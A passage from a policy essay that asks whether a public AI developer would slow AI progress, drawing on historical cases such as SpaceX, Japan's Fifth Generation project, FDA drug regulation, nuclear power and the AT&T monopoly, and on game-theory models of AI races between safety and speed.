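This finding gives some reason to doubt that public ownership would slow AI development, because public bodies often have a duty to publish and open results let other people move faster. A public developer that wanted to slow the field would have to keep its advances closed, as Celera did. Unless it made exceptions, this would also hold back outside researchers who wanted to study the safety of its models.

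### NASA and SpaceX

Falcon 9, a rocket developed by SpaceX, is a popular example of a private company doing a government's job for much less money. In late 2010 NASA used a cost model and the rocket's technical details to estimate that developing it would have cost $3.98 billion in NASA's traditional way and $1.70 billion under a more commercial approach. In *Statement on Launch Costs from SpaceX CEO Elon Musk*, Musk says development actually cost just over $300 million and took four and a half years from a blank sheet to the first launch.

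By that estimate, NASA's traditional approach would have cost thirteen times as much, but NASA soon revised it. After visiting SpaceX, its staff learned that the original inputs had counted some of the rocket's structure as electronics and had missed how much SpaceX was reusing from its earlier rocket, Falcon 1. NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) put the revised cost at $1.38 billion under a traditional contract and $443 million under a fixed-price one. In a traditional contract, the government pays the company's costs plus a fee and so bears any overrun, while in a fixed-price contract the company bears it.

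About half of the remaining gap comes from items that NASA included only in the traditional estimate: $104 million for the contractor's fee, $94 million for programme support and a $285 million reserve for surprises. Without them, the traditional approach would cost about $900 million, twice as much as the fixed-price one. This twofold difference depends on the assumptions NASA staff entered into the model. They assumed an efficient team, lean management, stable requirements and no government oversight for the fixed-price case, and the opposite for the traditional case. These assumptions may be fair, but the model could not test them.

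NASA also describes the estimates as independent of schedule, so they are evidence about cost but not pace. The Space Launch System and Falcon 9 allow a rough comparison of pace. In 2010, Congress told NASA to have the Space Launch System ready by the end of 2016, but it first flew in November 2022, twelve years after the order. Falcon 9 took less than half as long, though it was a much smaller rocket. Both projects took at least twice as long as planned.

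SpaceX also had government support. NASA paid the company $396 million toward Falcon 9 and its Dragon capsule, in fixed instalments as it reached milestones. NASA also supported a second company, and replaced it when it failed to raise enough private money. Rivalry helped in this case because the government had arranged it and did not pay companies that missed their milestones.

SpaceX attributed the low cost mainly to a small workforce, few outside suppliers and little unused infrastructure. It estimated that each dollar of work sent to a subcontractor really cost $3 to $5. An AI developer would save less this way because much of its money goes to chips and electricity, which even a lean company has to buy.

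### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Fifth Generation project, a state-led attempt to build intelligent computers, is the closest precedent in subject. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced the plan in October 1981 and set up a research institute, ICOT, to carry it out. The machines were supposed to converse with people in ordinary language. According to Creative Computing (1984), the government planned to spend about $450 million over ten years and expected industry to contribute at least as much. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that the project eventually received ¥54 billion, or $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers.

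The project ran for its planned ten years but narrowed its goals early on. *Japan's Fifth Generation Project* (Laws, 1984), which summarizes a *New York Times* article, reports that by August 1984 the project had cut back its work on vision, speech and translation. Its researchers concentrated on parallel computers, which work on many parts of a problem at once, and on programming them in the language of formal logic. They built these machines, and the computer scientist Shapiro (1992) judged that ICOT had reached its technical goals and shown that the approach was practical, but not that it was better than the alternatives.

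By then the computer industry had gone in another direction. *The New York Times* reported in June 1992 that the Japanese government was offering the Fifth Generation project's software free to anyone, including foreigners. The article, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, described Japan's ability to stick to a long-term plan as a strength that had become a liability. Warren's *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* similarly blames the programme's plan, which fixed phases, milestones and hardware in advance, as if basic research were product development.

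ICOT's own account, *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, describes more flexibility. Managers planned each of the three stages at the end of the previous one, and the budget was meant to depend on results. Both descriptions may be accurate, since ICOT could revise the details of its work but could hardly abandon the logic machines it was created to build.

The project's defenders think critics judged it by the wrong standard. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that it was meant to do basic research for the international community, not to make Japanese industry more competitive. Private companies also did badly with the AI of the 1980s. Several American firms sold expensive computers designed for LISP, the main programming language of AI research, but cheaper workstations soon destroyed their market, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution*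 (1999). Since public and private developers both relied on ideas that did not work well enough, the disappointment in Japan is weak evidence about whether public or private ownership is better. Ownership may have mattered more afterwards, because a company with no customers runs out of money, while ICOT could keep going for its full ten years.

Foreign rivals responded to the announcement of Japan's Fifth Generation project long before there was any technology to compete with. Treleaven's *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* traces both the European Commission's ESPRIT programme and Britain's £350 million Alvey programme to the announcement. In the United States, a group of companies formed a research consortium, and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began its Strategic Computing programme, on which it spent an extra $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. Total federal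 funding for AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988.

Some of this spending would have happened anyway. Roland's *Strategic Computing* (2002) also points to better chips and President Reagan's military build-up. It describes how DARPA's director linked the programme to worries in Congress about Japan. The executive summary of DARPA's own plan, also called *Strategic Computing* (1983), justifies the programme by military needs and does not mention Japan. The AI pioneer John McCarthy (1983) noticed that Western computer scientists were using the Japanese project to spur their governments on, and complained of "apocalyptic language" suggesting that only one country's computer industry could survive.

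Garvey points out that the supposed threat was an open, international project with no plans for commercial products. Garvey's later paper, *“AI for Social Good” and the First AI Arms Race* (2020), describes the result as a global arms race that lasted more than a decade. Despite the spending, DARPA never got the thinking machines it had promised, though it did make advances in computing. Alvey largely met its technical objectives and trained many researchers, but the British companies that took part kept losing ground. Georghiou, who helped evaluate Alvey, recalls in *To every thing there is a season* (2018) that one project had to use British hardware that someone compared to a Trabant, when the American equivalent was a Ferrari.

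A government that announced a public AI project in order to develop AI slowly could provoke the same reaction. Other governments, including China's, would see the project's budget and ambition before they saw any restraint, and might not believe the restraint was real.

### Public money and private research

People remember these projects because they succeeded spectacularly or failed in public, so the projects cannot show how public developers usually perform. The Manhattan Project proves that a public project can be fast, but it is not evidence of how often public projects are fast. The cases also differ in much more than ownership, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of ownership.

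Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, avoid the problem of hand-picked cases by studying many industries at once. They ask how private research changes when a government spends more on research and development (R&D). Private spending might fall because the government is paying for work that companies would have done or hiring the scientists they need, or it might rise because public research opens up new products or pays for equipment and skills that companies can reuse.

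The researchers use data on industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on individual firms in France. Governments may favour industries that are already growing or rescue those in trouble, so a simple comparison would mislead. The researchers therefore use changes in defence research budgets, which depend largely on wars and politics, to predict how much public money each industry would receive. They then look at what its companies spent afterwards.

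Moretti and colleagues found that a 10 percent rise in government-funded R&D led companies in the same industry to increase their own R&D by 5 to 6 percent. Productivity also rose, and companies in the same industry in other countries spent more on R&D. In the United States, each extra dollar of defence R&D led to about 52 cents of private R&D, according to ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2021).

If AI follows this pattern, a large public programme that worked alongside private developers would speed them up, and some of the benefit would go to competitors abroad. That would suit a government seeking faster progress at home but defeat the purpose of a public option meant to slow development.

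Much government-funded R&D, especially in defence, takes place inside private companies, which can build on it in their other work. If a government nationalised every AI lab, it would instead replace private research, so an estimate of how companies respond to extra public money would not apply.

Even for a public option, the estimate may be too optimistic when applied to AI, because the supply of advanced chips and experienced researchers cannot grow quickly. A public lab that bought a large share of the chips would drive up their price. Private labs might then spend more and still end up with fewer chips, and their higher spending could appear in R&D statistics as an increase in private research.

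## What regulation did to innovation in other industries

Critics of a slower public developer often point to industries that governments already regulate. James Erwin argues in The Hill's *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation* that government control held back nuclear energy and the internet. He says the Pentagon delayed the internet by as much as 17 years by restricting membership of ARPANET, its early computer network. That figure is the time from 1966, when work on ARPANET began, to 1983, when a common language first linked the separate networks. It would be the true delay only if private companies could have built the internet in 1966.

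Better evidence comes from economists who measured what happened when an industry's rules changed or a regulator delayed a product. In drugs, medical devices and nuclear power, companies needed official approval before anyone could use their products. In telephones and electricity, regulators shielded monopolies from competition and controlled their prices in return.

### New drugs after 1962

Until 1962, an American company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, and the FDA had at most 180 days to object. That year, Congress removed the time limit, gave the FDA control over how companies tested drugs on people, and required proof that a drug worked.

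Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) estimated the number of drugs that companies would have launched without the new law. Launches of new chemical compounds averaged 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman fitted a statistical model to data from 1948 to 1962, using the number of prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. The model projected about 41 launches a year for the later period, so Peltzman attributed the entire drop to the law.

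Peltzman's model rests on just 15 yearly observations, and drug launches had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 shortly before the law passed. The model accounts for that earlier fall, but the FDA argued that drug companies were running out of good research opportunities. A shortage of ideas should have affected Britain too, yet American companies went from launching 13 percent more new drugs than British ones in 1960–61 to only about half as many in 1966–71.

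Critics called the American slowdown the "drug lag". According to a Cato Institute essay on drug approval, development times rose from a couple of years to most of a decade, and by 1976 a new drug cost 10 to 20 times as much to develop as in the early 1960s. Peltzman's own figures suggest the law roughly doubled research costs by the late 1960s, so inflation and other causes must explain much of the later increase.

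Fewer drugs would be no loss if the missing ones did not work. Supporters of the law had complained that companies made exaggerated claims for minor variants of old drugs. Peltzman reasoned that if companies were fooling doctors, the doctors would prescribe a new drug eagerly and abandon it once they saw how little it did. But drugs launched in 1960–62 had the same share of their markets, 8.3 percent, after four years as after one.

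Peltzman valued the lost drugs by their consumer surplus, the difference between the most that buyers would pay for them and what they actually pay. A year's new drugs gave patients about $52 million in annual surplus before the law and $10 million after it, a loss of $42 million. Since drugs stay useful for years, he divided that annual loss by a discount rate of 10 percent to get $420 million. After allowing for wasted spending and changes in demand, he estimated a net loss of between $330 million and $400 million for every year the law was in force. He compared this to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on prescriptions.

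The weak point is the assumption that doctors learn within four years whether a drug works. They often can't, which is why controlled trials exist, because each doctor treats few patients with any one drug and many patients recover anyway. Peltzman therefore also checked the American Medical Association's ratings. Of the 80 rated drugs from 1960–62, 16 were ineffective, unproven or no better than a cheaper drug, compared with 9 of the 94 from 1964–70. Peltzman thought the difference statistically uncertain and counted doubtful cases generously.

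If the same proportions hold for unrated drugs, these ratings suggest that the number of useful new drugs fell from about 30 a year to about 15, while the number of doubtful ones fell from about seven to one or two. The law seems to have screened out most of the doubtful drugs, but about 15 of the 21 drugs lost each year would have worked. Some of those 15 may have added little to existing treatments.

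Peltzman's paper leaves out safety, although a safety scandal got the law passed. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in Europe, but the FDA had kept it off the American market under the old rules. The Cato Institute (2024) points out that the agency was still reviewing the drug and would probably have approved it eventually, and cites two drug researchers who believe that even the 1962 rules would not have stopped it. If they are right, the slow review protected Americans mainly by giving evidence from Europe time to arrive. The manufacturer had, however, been able to give thalidomide to American doctors for loosely regulated experiments, and the new law let the FDA halt trials like these. No one knows how many injuries this prevented.

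A government can also speed up approvals if it wants to. *Peltzman Revisited*, a modern update of Peltzman's work, finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

### Medical devices

In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Dora Stern compares approval times for high-risk medical devices such as coronary stents. The first device in a new category spends 34 percent longer in review than the versions competitors submit later. The difference is 7.2 months, which implies a wait of about 28 months instead of 21.

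Fierce Biotech reports Stern's rough estimate that the delay costs $6.7 million, on top of an average $94 million to bring a high-risk device to market. Small companies seem to avoid going first. Private firms with revenues below $500 million make 14 percent of the follow-on devices but 7 percent of the truly new ones. A study of review times leaves out devices that companies never submitted.

The extra wait had little to do with how novel the technology was, which suggests that much of it arose because officials had not yet decided what evidence to ask for. According to the Smith School of Business's summary, Stern suggests that officials publish guidance earlier and communicate better, which would shorten the wait without dropping any test.

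Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when the FDA relaxed its rules for some types of medical device but not others. Companies released more and better new technologies of the relaxed types, with the largest gains among small and inexperienced firms. A Cato Institute brief on this research estimates that patients and hospitals are missing up to $55 billion a year in benefits, if the pattern holds for all 2,500 types of moderate-risk device.

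According to the same brief, deregulation can make devices safer, perhaps because manufacturers who can no longer point to official approval worry more about lawsuits. But the FDA presumably chose to deregulate devices it already considered fairly safe, so the result may not apply to riskier devices such as artificial heart valves. Stern's study does not measure safety. There is therefore little evidence that stricter device rules protected patients, at least for moderate-risk devices.

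Evidence from Europe is thinner still. According to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, the claim that the EU's newer device rules reduce innovation rested until recently on manufacturers' own reports. The review describes a 2026 economic model of one way the rules could have this effect. A patent's term starts when the company files for it, so each month of review leaves one month less of protected sales. In the model, three extra years of protection for the highest-risk devices would raise development effort aimed at the EU by about 13 percent. A government that wants long reviews could therefore offset part of the lost incentive by extending protection.

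### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the usual example of an industry stifled by safety rules. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) studied 107 American plants and found that construction costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Even among plants built to the same standard design, later ones usually cost more than the first.

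Indirect costs such as engineering work, supervision and temporary buildings accounted for 72 percent of the increase in reactor construction costs between 1976 and 1987. Eash-Gates and colleagues modeled one component in detail, the steel and concrete containment building that keeps radioactive material in during an accident. They attributed about 30 percent of its cost increase from 1976 to 2017 to inspectors and other safety staff interrupting the work. Redesigns by the manufacturer and falling productivity accounted for most of the rest. According to interviews with workers, crews were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, largely because of missing tools and materials, crowded work areas and clashing schedules.

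Safety rules may account for more than the 30 percent. Some redesigns were meant to improve safety, and constantly changing requirements may have indirectly hurt morale and productivity. The containment building's direct costs were also only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's total, so the result might differ for other components.

Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, divided responsibility for a whole plant's cost overrun among the parties involved. They started from two official 1987 cost models of the same reactor type. A well-run project took 72 months, while a typical one took 98 months and cost $1.31 billion more, including interest. The table shows who caused the difference, according to their model.

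| Cause | Share of extra cost | Share of extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Designers and managers | 40.6% | 27.8% |
| Construction subcontractors | 26.1% | 19.1% |
| Nuclear regulator | 22.2% | 13.0% |
| Equipment suppliers | 11.2% | 40.1% |

The regulator's share of the delay is a little over three months. But Forsyth and colleagues assumed, rather than measured, that the regulator was to blame whenever builders had to redo work because a design was incomplete. Their method also compares two plants that both had to satisfy American safety rules, so it captures the disruption that regulators caused on a badly run site but misses the burden the rules placed on every plant. In the government database behind their cost models, most of the rise in costs is attributed to "accountability type requirements", which include inspection and regulatory review but also ordinary project control. The true share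 may be well above 22 percent, but the available methods can't determine it.

None of these studies measures how much safer the rules made reactors. A Cato Institute essay on nuclear energy notes that some rules responded to real accidents, such as the 1975 fire in a cable room at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, but that nobody knows whether the rules as a whole were worth their cost. The United States has had no reactor accident as serious as Three Mile Island since 1979, though better training is probably part of the reason. The safety gained from a strict rule also depends partly on what people use instead, and where utilities burned coal instead of building reactors, air pollution offset part of the gain.

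### The telephone monopoly

Until 1984 AT&T's Bell System ran most of the American telephone network as a regulated monopoly. Regulators let it charge enough to cover its costs and earn a fair return on its investment. In exchange, it needed permission from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) or state officials to offer many new services.

Hausman (1997), in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, estimated what customers lost when regulation delayed two new services. The first was voice mail, which AT&T applied to offer in 1981. The FCC refused to let the company combine it with ordinary telephone service, fearing that telephone customers would subsidise it. The court that broke up AT&T then barred the local telephone companies from offering it. The service started in 1990, five to seven years late.

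To value voice mail, Hausman used differences in price and demand across 18 states to estimate the price at which nobody would buy it. In the most cautious estimate, demand falls in a straight line and reaches zero at about $13 a month. The actual price was about $8, so the keenest customer gained $5 a month and the average customer half that. With 16 million subscribers, this comes to $480 million a year. Hausman's preferred demand curve gives $1.27 billion a year.

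The mobile phone was a much larger case. Hausman argues that the technology was ready in the early 1970s, but American service did not begin until 1983 because the FCC could not decide whether AT&T, its competitors or both should provide it. Meanwhile, companies in Scandinavia and Japan were selling mobile service with equipment that AT&T's Bell Labs had invented. Hausman estimates that the delay lasted seven to ten years and cost American consumers close to $100 billion.

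The economist Ariel Pakes, in a comment published with the paper, objects that such estimates depend on demand at prices nobody charged. Taken literally, Hausman's demand curve for mobile phones implies an infinite benefit. Pakes also points out that the paper leaves out any possible benefits of the delay, such as preventing one company from gaining a dominant position. Even so, Pakes finds the lower estimates believable, and they put the loss from the mobile phone delay on the order of $20 billion.

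A case from Indiana suggests that the form of regulation mattered. *Telecommunications Regulation and New Services* compares the state's telephone services under traditional profit regulation and under a looser system. The telephone company created new services three times as fast under the looser system, and approval delays nearly disappeared. The evidence covers only one state, and regulators may loosen the rules just when new technology makes new services easier to offer.

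The R Street Institute essay, which uses this history to argue against nationalising AI, quotes the economist Alfred Kahn on why regulators protect incumbents. Kahn, who later abolished the airline regulator he had been appointed to run, observed that a commission responsible for an industry comes to identify the public interest with "that of the existing companies". He reasoned that the commission needs those companies to keep the service running, so it has little enthusiasm for newcomers who might weaken them.

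Yet AT&T's protected monopoly also supported one of the most productive laboratories in history. Researchers at Bell Labs invented the transistor and the first practical solar cell, founded information theory and worked out the principles of the mobile network. Telephone customers paid for much of this work through their bills, and no competitor could undercut AT&T by skipping the research. Bell's scientists could therefore spend years on questions with no obvious product.

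In 1956 AT&T settled an antitrust lawsuit by agreeing to license all its existing patents free of charge. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) compared later inventions that built on those patents with inventions that built on closely matched patents from other owners, and found that the settlement led to a lasting increase in innovation. In a 2017 version of the paper, Watzinger and colleagues put the increase at 17 percent and credited it mainly to young and small companies.

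All of the gain came outside telecommunications. Bell still ran the telephone network and bought most of its equipment from its own subsidiary, so an inventor with a better telephone switch had almost nobody to sell it to. Free patents did not help much where the monopoly remained. The study tracks patents, which are an imperfect measure of useful invention, but that flaw does not easily explain the difference between industries.

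### Electricity utilities

During the 1990s many American states began to open their electricity markets to competition. Sanyal and Cohen (2009), in *Powering Progress*, found that utilities' total spending on research and development fell by 78.6 percent after this restructuring. If protection from competition had made utilities lazy, they should have done more research once they lost it.

The timing suggests that competition was at least partly responsible. Using data from 1990 to 2000, Sanyal and Cohen found that companies cut research at the first signs of restructuring, or when they expected it. Spending recovered once the new rules became clear, then dropped again when the laws passed. States also opened their markets at different times, which helps separate the effect of competition from a nationwide decline in energy research.

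A monopoly utility could usually recover the cost of research from its customers. It could also share the results with utilities in other regions, since they were not its rivals. A company in a competitive market has to worry that others will copy the results and charge less.

Lower spending does not prove that innovation slowed, because some of the earlier research may have been wasteful and the companies that make generators and turbines do their own research. Competition also had mixed effects on different kinds of research. Sanyal (2004), in *Powering a Green Progress*, found that deregulation reduced research on limiting environmental damage, while effective competition increased that research. The reduction was larger, so on balance a 1 percent increase in overall market competition reduced environmental research by 1.1 percent.

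This result matters for AI because safety research, like research on pollution, mostly benefits people who are not the company's customers. A protected public lab could do more of this research than a private lab under competitive pressure, provided its managers wanted to.

### How far this applies to AI

In each of these industries, a private company wanted to sell something and a separate authority could refuse. A public AI developer would remove some of that friction. The FCC delayed mobile phones because companies were fighting over who should provide them, and a single public developer would have no domestic rivals. But officials at a public lab would still have a reason for caution that has little to do with actual risk, because the public blames an official who approves a harmful product but rarely notices when a useful one arrives late.

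Making one agency both developer and regulator can also remove a safeguard. The Atomic Energy Commission, which Erwin uses as a warning, built American nuclear weapons and oversaw nuclear safety. It tested bombs within sight of Las Vegas and, as The Hill article puts it, "lied about it". By the 1970s this record had damaged its reputation so badly that Congress abolished it and gave safety oversight to a separate commission. A public AI lab would need an outside inspector as much as a private lab does.

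Most of these rules also governed sales, while the AI debate is largely about research. When AT&T was barred from selling mobile service, Bell Labs still knew how the technology worked. Likewise, a developer barred from releasing a model can still train a better one and use it internally, perhaps to speed up its own research. A ban on release would slow a private developer mainly by cutting its income. A public lab does not depend on sales, so release rules alone might hardly slow its research.

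The 1962 drug law comes closest to a limit on development because it controlled trials as well as sales, but it left companies free to discover compounds in the laboratory. Nobody in these industries had to limit how capable an invention could become, so the studies can't be used to estimate the effect of a cap on AI training.

Stern's result suggests that slow approval may have a benefit, because companies gain less from being first if the first to try something new waits longer for approval than those that follow. If reviewers of AI models took the most time over the first model with a dangerous new ability, they could weaken the incentive to race, at least among developers who needed their approval.

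Foreign AI developers might not need the American market. American drug rules reach any company that wants to sell to American patients, and Peltzman noted that most new British drugs came from firms with large sales in the United States. When American rules made a drug too expensive to develop, British patients went without it too. An American AI rule could similarly restrict a foreign developer that depended on American customers. It would have less effect on a Chinese developer with a large market at home, or on an open-weight model. If the United States ran its own public lab slowly but had no rule on sales, foreign developers would face no restriction.

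The mobile phone is the better comparison for that case. American indecision delayed the service in the United States while Scandinavian and Japanese companies went ahead, but by the end of 1996, 42 million mobile phones were in use there. A country can re-enter the telephone market fairly easily, but catching up in AI may be harder if the leading systems help their owners build the next ones.

Harm from AI may cross borders more easily than harm from drugs. The United States protected American children by keeping thalidomide out of pharmacies while other countries sold it, and it could learn from what happened abroad. But fallout from the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986 spread across much of Europe, including countries with strict rules of their own. An AI system that helped someone start a pandemic would be more like Chernobyl than thalidomide. Waiting to learn from another country's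 mistakes works only if the first big mistake is limited and stays abroad.

The record suggests that approval rules would delay new AI products by months or years and favour large companies. A public monopoly with secure funding might look more like the Bell System, with strong research and slow delivery to customers. That would not help someone worried about dangerous capabilities, because it would delay the public's access to them but not their development in the laboratory.

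Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much risk it removes. In a made-up example, a year's delay costs a country $500 billion in lost benefits, an AI disaster would cost it $50 trillion, and the chance of a disaster is 4 percent. If all of that risk comes from the domestic developer and the delay halves it, the expected saving is 2 percent of $50 trillion, or $1 trillion, and the delay is worthwhile. If three-quarters of the risk comes from abroad, halving the domestic part saves only $250 billion, which is less than the delay costs. The saving shrinks further if the delay lets a less careful foreign developer take the lead. Peltzman and Hausman show how to estimate the lost benefits, but neither shows how to estimate the reduction in risk, which the case for a slower public developer depends on.

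## How rivalry creates risk and what one public developer would change

The case for a slower public developer depends on the assumption that competition itself makes AI more dangerous. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, can make this assumption precise. It helps separate the danger of having several developers from the danger of private ownership, but it can't supply a real probability of disaster.

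### Patent races

In a patent race, several firms look for the same invention and only the first to find it earns anything. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modelled a race between identical firms. Each firm spends a sum *x* at the start, which gives it a chance *h* of succeeding in any one year. The winner gets a prize worth *V*. If the firm's rivals have a combined yearly chance *a*, and the discount rate is *r*, the firm's expected profit is:

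*Vh* / (*a* + *h* + *r*) − *x*

A firm that spends more may bring the invention forward. It may also take the prize from a rival that would otherwise have won. For the last dollar spent, the ratio of the first gain to the second is *r*, the discount rate, to *a*, the rivals' chance of success each year. If *r* is 5 percent and *a* is 20 percent, four-fifths of the firm's extra income comes at its rivals' expense. The firm has no reason to care about their loss, so every firm spends more than would be best for all of them together. Loury also found that too many firms enter the race.

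In Loury's model, adding rivals made each firm spend less, but the first success still came sooner because more firms were trying. In a made-up example, if two firms each have a 20 percent chance of success a year, the first success takes 30 months on average, while with five firms at 12 percent each it takes 20 months.

*Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) changed one assumption, so that firms pay for research continuously until one of them wins instead of paying for everything at the start. With that change, more rivalry makes each firm spend more. Frontier AI involves both kinds of cost, since a developer commits to a data centre years ahead but pays its researchers every month. Removing a rival should therefore delay the first success, but it could make the remaining developers spend either less or more.

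Patent-race models alone do not justify slowing AI. They do not include any danger from the technology, so the firms go "too fast" only in the sense that they waste money. Even that conclusion leaves out any benefit to the public beyond the winner's prize. A useful invention is often worth far more to its users than its seller earns, so a race that looks wasteful to the firms may still be too slow for everyone else.

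They also treat research as a lottery in which past work doesn't improve a firm's present chances. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, showed that when experience counts, a follower may give up even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's, unless it can hope to jump ahead. By that logic, a secure lead would end an AI race, but followers that can copy the leader's methods or find a better one have a reason to stay in.

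### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) added the possibility of disaster. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

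A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, the first team values that outcome at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. Teams don't mind who wins when *e* is 0, but losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *es*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in those cases the cut only adds ε to the chance of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

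*es*/µ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = µ/(*en*)

If this exceeds 1, teams take every precaution. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, so it rises with the number of teams and with their enmity. It falls as µ rises, because when µ is large, skill decides the race and teams gain little by skipping precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues derived similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table uses their formulas with µ = 1, where moving from the worst possible team to the best adds as much speed as abandoning all precautions.

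| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The percentages show the direction in which risk moves. They are not forecasts, because nobody can measure µ or *e* for real developers. In this model, risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Once everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team sets its safety at Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second-place team. It therefore takes fewer precautions when its rival is close, and can take every precaution when its lead is large enough. Adding teams generally raises the risk, but if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, more teams can slightly lower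 it, since the winner is then likely to be a strong team that didn't need to skimp on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. In their model, a team with no rivals takes every precaution because it has nobody to lose to, which is the simplest argument for merging all developers into one. But a private monopolist would be just as careful as a public one, since all the danger in the model comes from the fear of losing. The model also assumes that enough precaution removes the risk completely. If nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI safe, even a developer with unlimited time could cause a disaster.

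A merger in one country would also leave foreign teams in the race. Suppose there are five American teams and one Chinese team, every team knows the others' capabilities, µ is 1 and enmity is 0.5. The risk is then 72 percent. If the Americans merge, two teams remain and the risk falls to 42 percent. But a contest between two national champions may be more bitter than one between companies. If enmity rises to 1, the risk is 67 percent, only 5 percentage points lower than before the merger. This calculation leaves out the possibility that the merged American team would be much stronger than any of the original five, which would give it a larger lead and more room for caution.

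Developers could reduce enmity without merging if they shared the prize. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, extended the race model to firms that promise to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes, so that a loser gets some satisfaction from the winner's success. If firms pledge half the prize, and regard the donated part as 40 percent as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 1 affects their choices as an enmity of 0.625 would without the pledge. For two teams in the example above, the risk falls from 67 to 49 percent. Bova and colleagues found that firms have most reason to join such an agreement when the race is most dangerous. But a winner with that much money and power might not keep its promise.

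Restraint can also leave developers worse off. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who copy whatever strategy is doing well. Unsafe developers work *s* times as fast as safe ones but risk, with probability *p*, a setback that destroys their gains. When the final prize is close, the results depend on two thresholds. If *p* is below 1 − 1/*s*, developers do better on average when all of them skip the precautions. If *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), safe behaviour spreads without regulation. Between these values, unsafe behaviour spreads even though developers would do better if all of them were safe. If unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast, regulation helps only when the risk is between 33 and 78 percent.

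Han and colleagues measure welfare by what the racers gain and lose. If a setback also hurts people outside the race, skipping precautions is worthwhile in fewer cases. Most of these models also leave out harm to outsiders, though it is the main reason ownership could matter.

### A public firm in the race

In economic theory, a private firm tries to maximise its profit, while a public firm tries to maximise social welfare, usually the sum of what customers and all firms gain. Delbono and Denicolò (1991), in *Regulating Innovative Activity*, compared a patent race between two private firms with one between a private firm and a public firm. With a public firm in the race, both firms invest less and the innovation arrives later, but social welfare is higher.

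The public firm spends less because it counts its rival's loss as well as its own gain. In the earlier example, four-fifths of what a private firm gained from the last dollar it spent was its rivals' loss. A public firm that maximises welfare would place no value on that part, and would spend only to get the invention sooner.

Whether the private firm also slows down depends on how research costs work. In Lee and Wilde's version of the race, a firm slows down when its rival does, but in Loury's, a firm that is level with its rival would respond to a small slowdown by spending more. Delbono and Denicolò's result is encouraging for supporters of a public AI developer, but it wouldn't hold in every race.

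The argument that rivalry makes firms invest too much in research also requires that nobody can imitate the winner. *Mixed Oligopoly and Public Enterprises* (Poyago-Theotoky, 2024), a survey of research on markets with both public and private firms, explains that when imitation is easy, firms invest too little because others can copy the result. A public firm is then useful because it is willing to do the research anyway. AI developers can copy a good deal from one another, so a public developer that only wanted to correct this market failure might have to go faster than private firms. It would need some other reason to go slowly, such as the risk of disaster.

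A public developer also has less reason for restraint if its rival is foreign. A government normally counts the welfare of its own country, and the survey describes models in which a public firm does the same. The whole prize is therefore a national gain if an American public developer takes it from a Chinese company, whereas the country gains nothing if the developer takes it from an American one. In Loury's formula, the public developer's goal against a foreign rival becomes the same as a private firm's, as long as American users would benefit equally from either winner. A government that also wanted military superiority would value the prize even more.

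A public developer competing with a foreign rival would still have some reason for caution. An AI disaster could harm Americans wherever it began, and a public developer that cared about them would weigh all of that harm, while a company might weigh only its own losses. But the public developer would also want to win as much as a company would, so the outcome depends on how seriously officials take the danger.

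In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a public option that tried to build the most capable AI systems would increase the risk, because it would add one more team to the race. It could avoid this only by not competing for first place.

### When rivals can hold each other back

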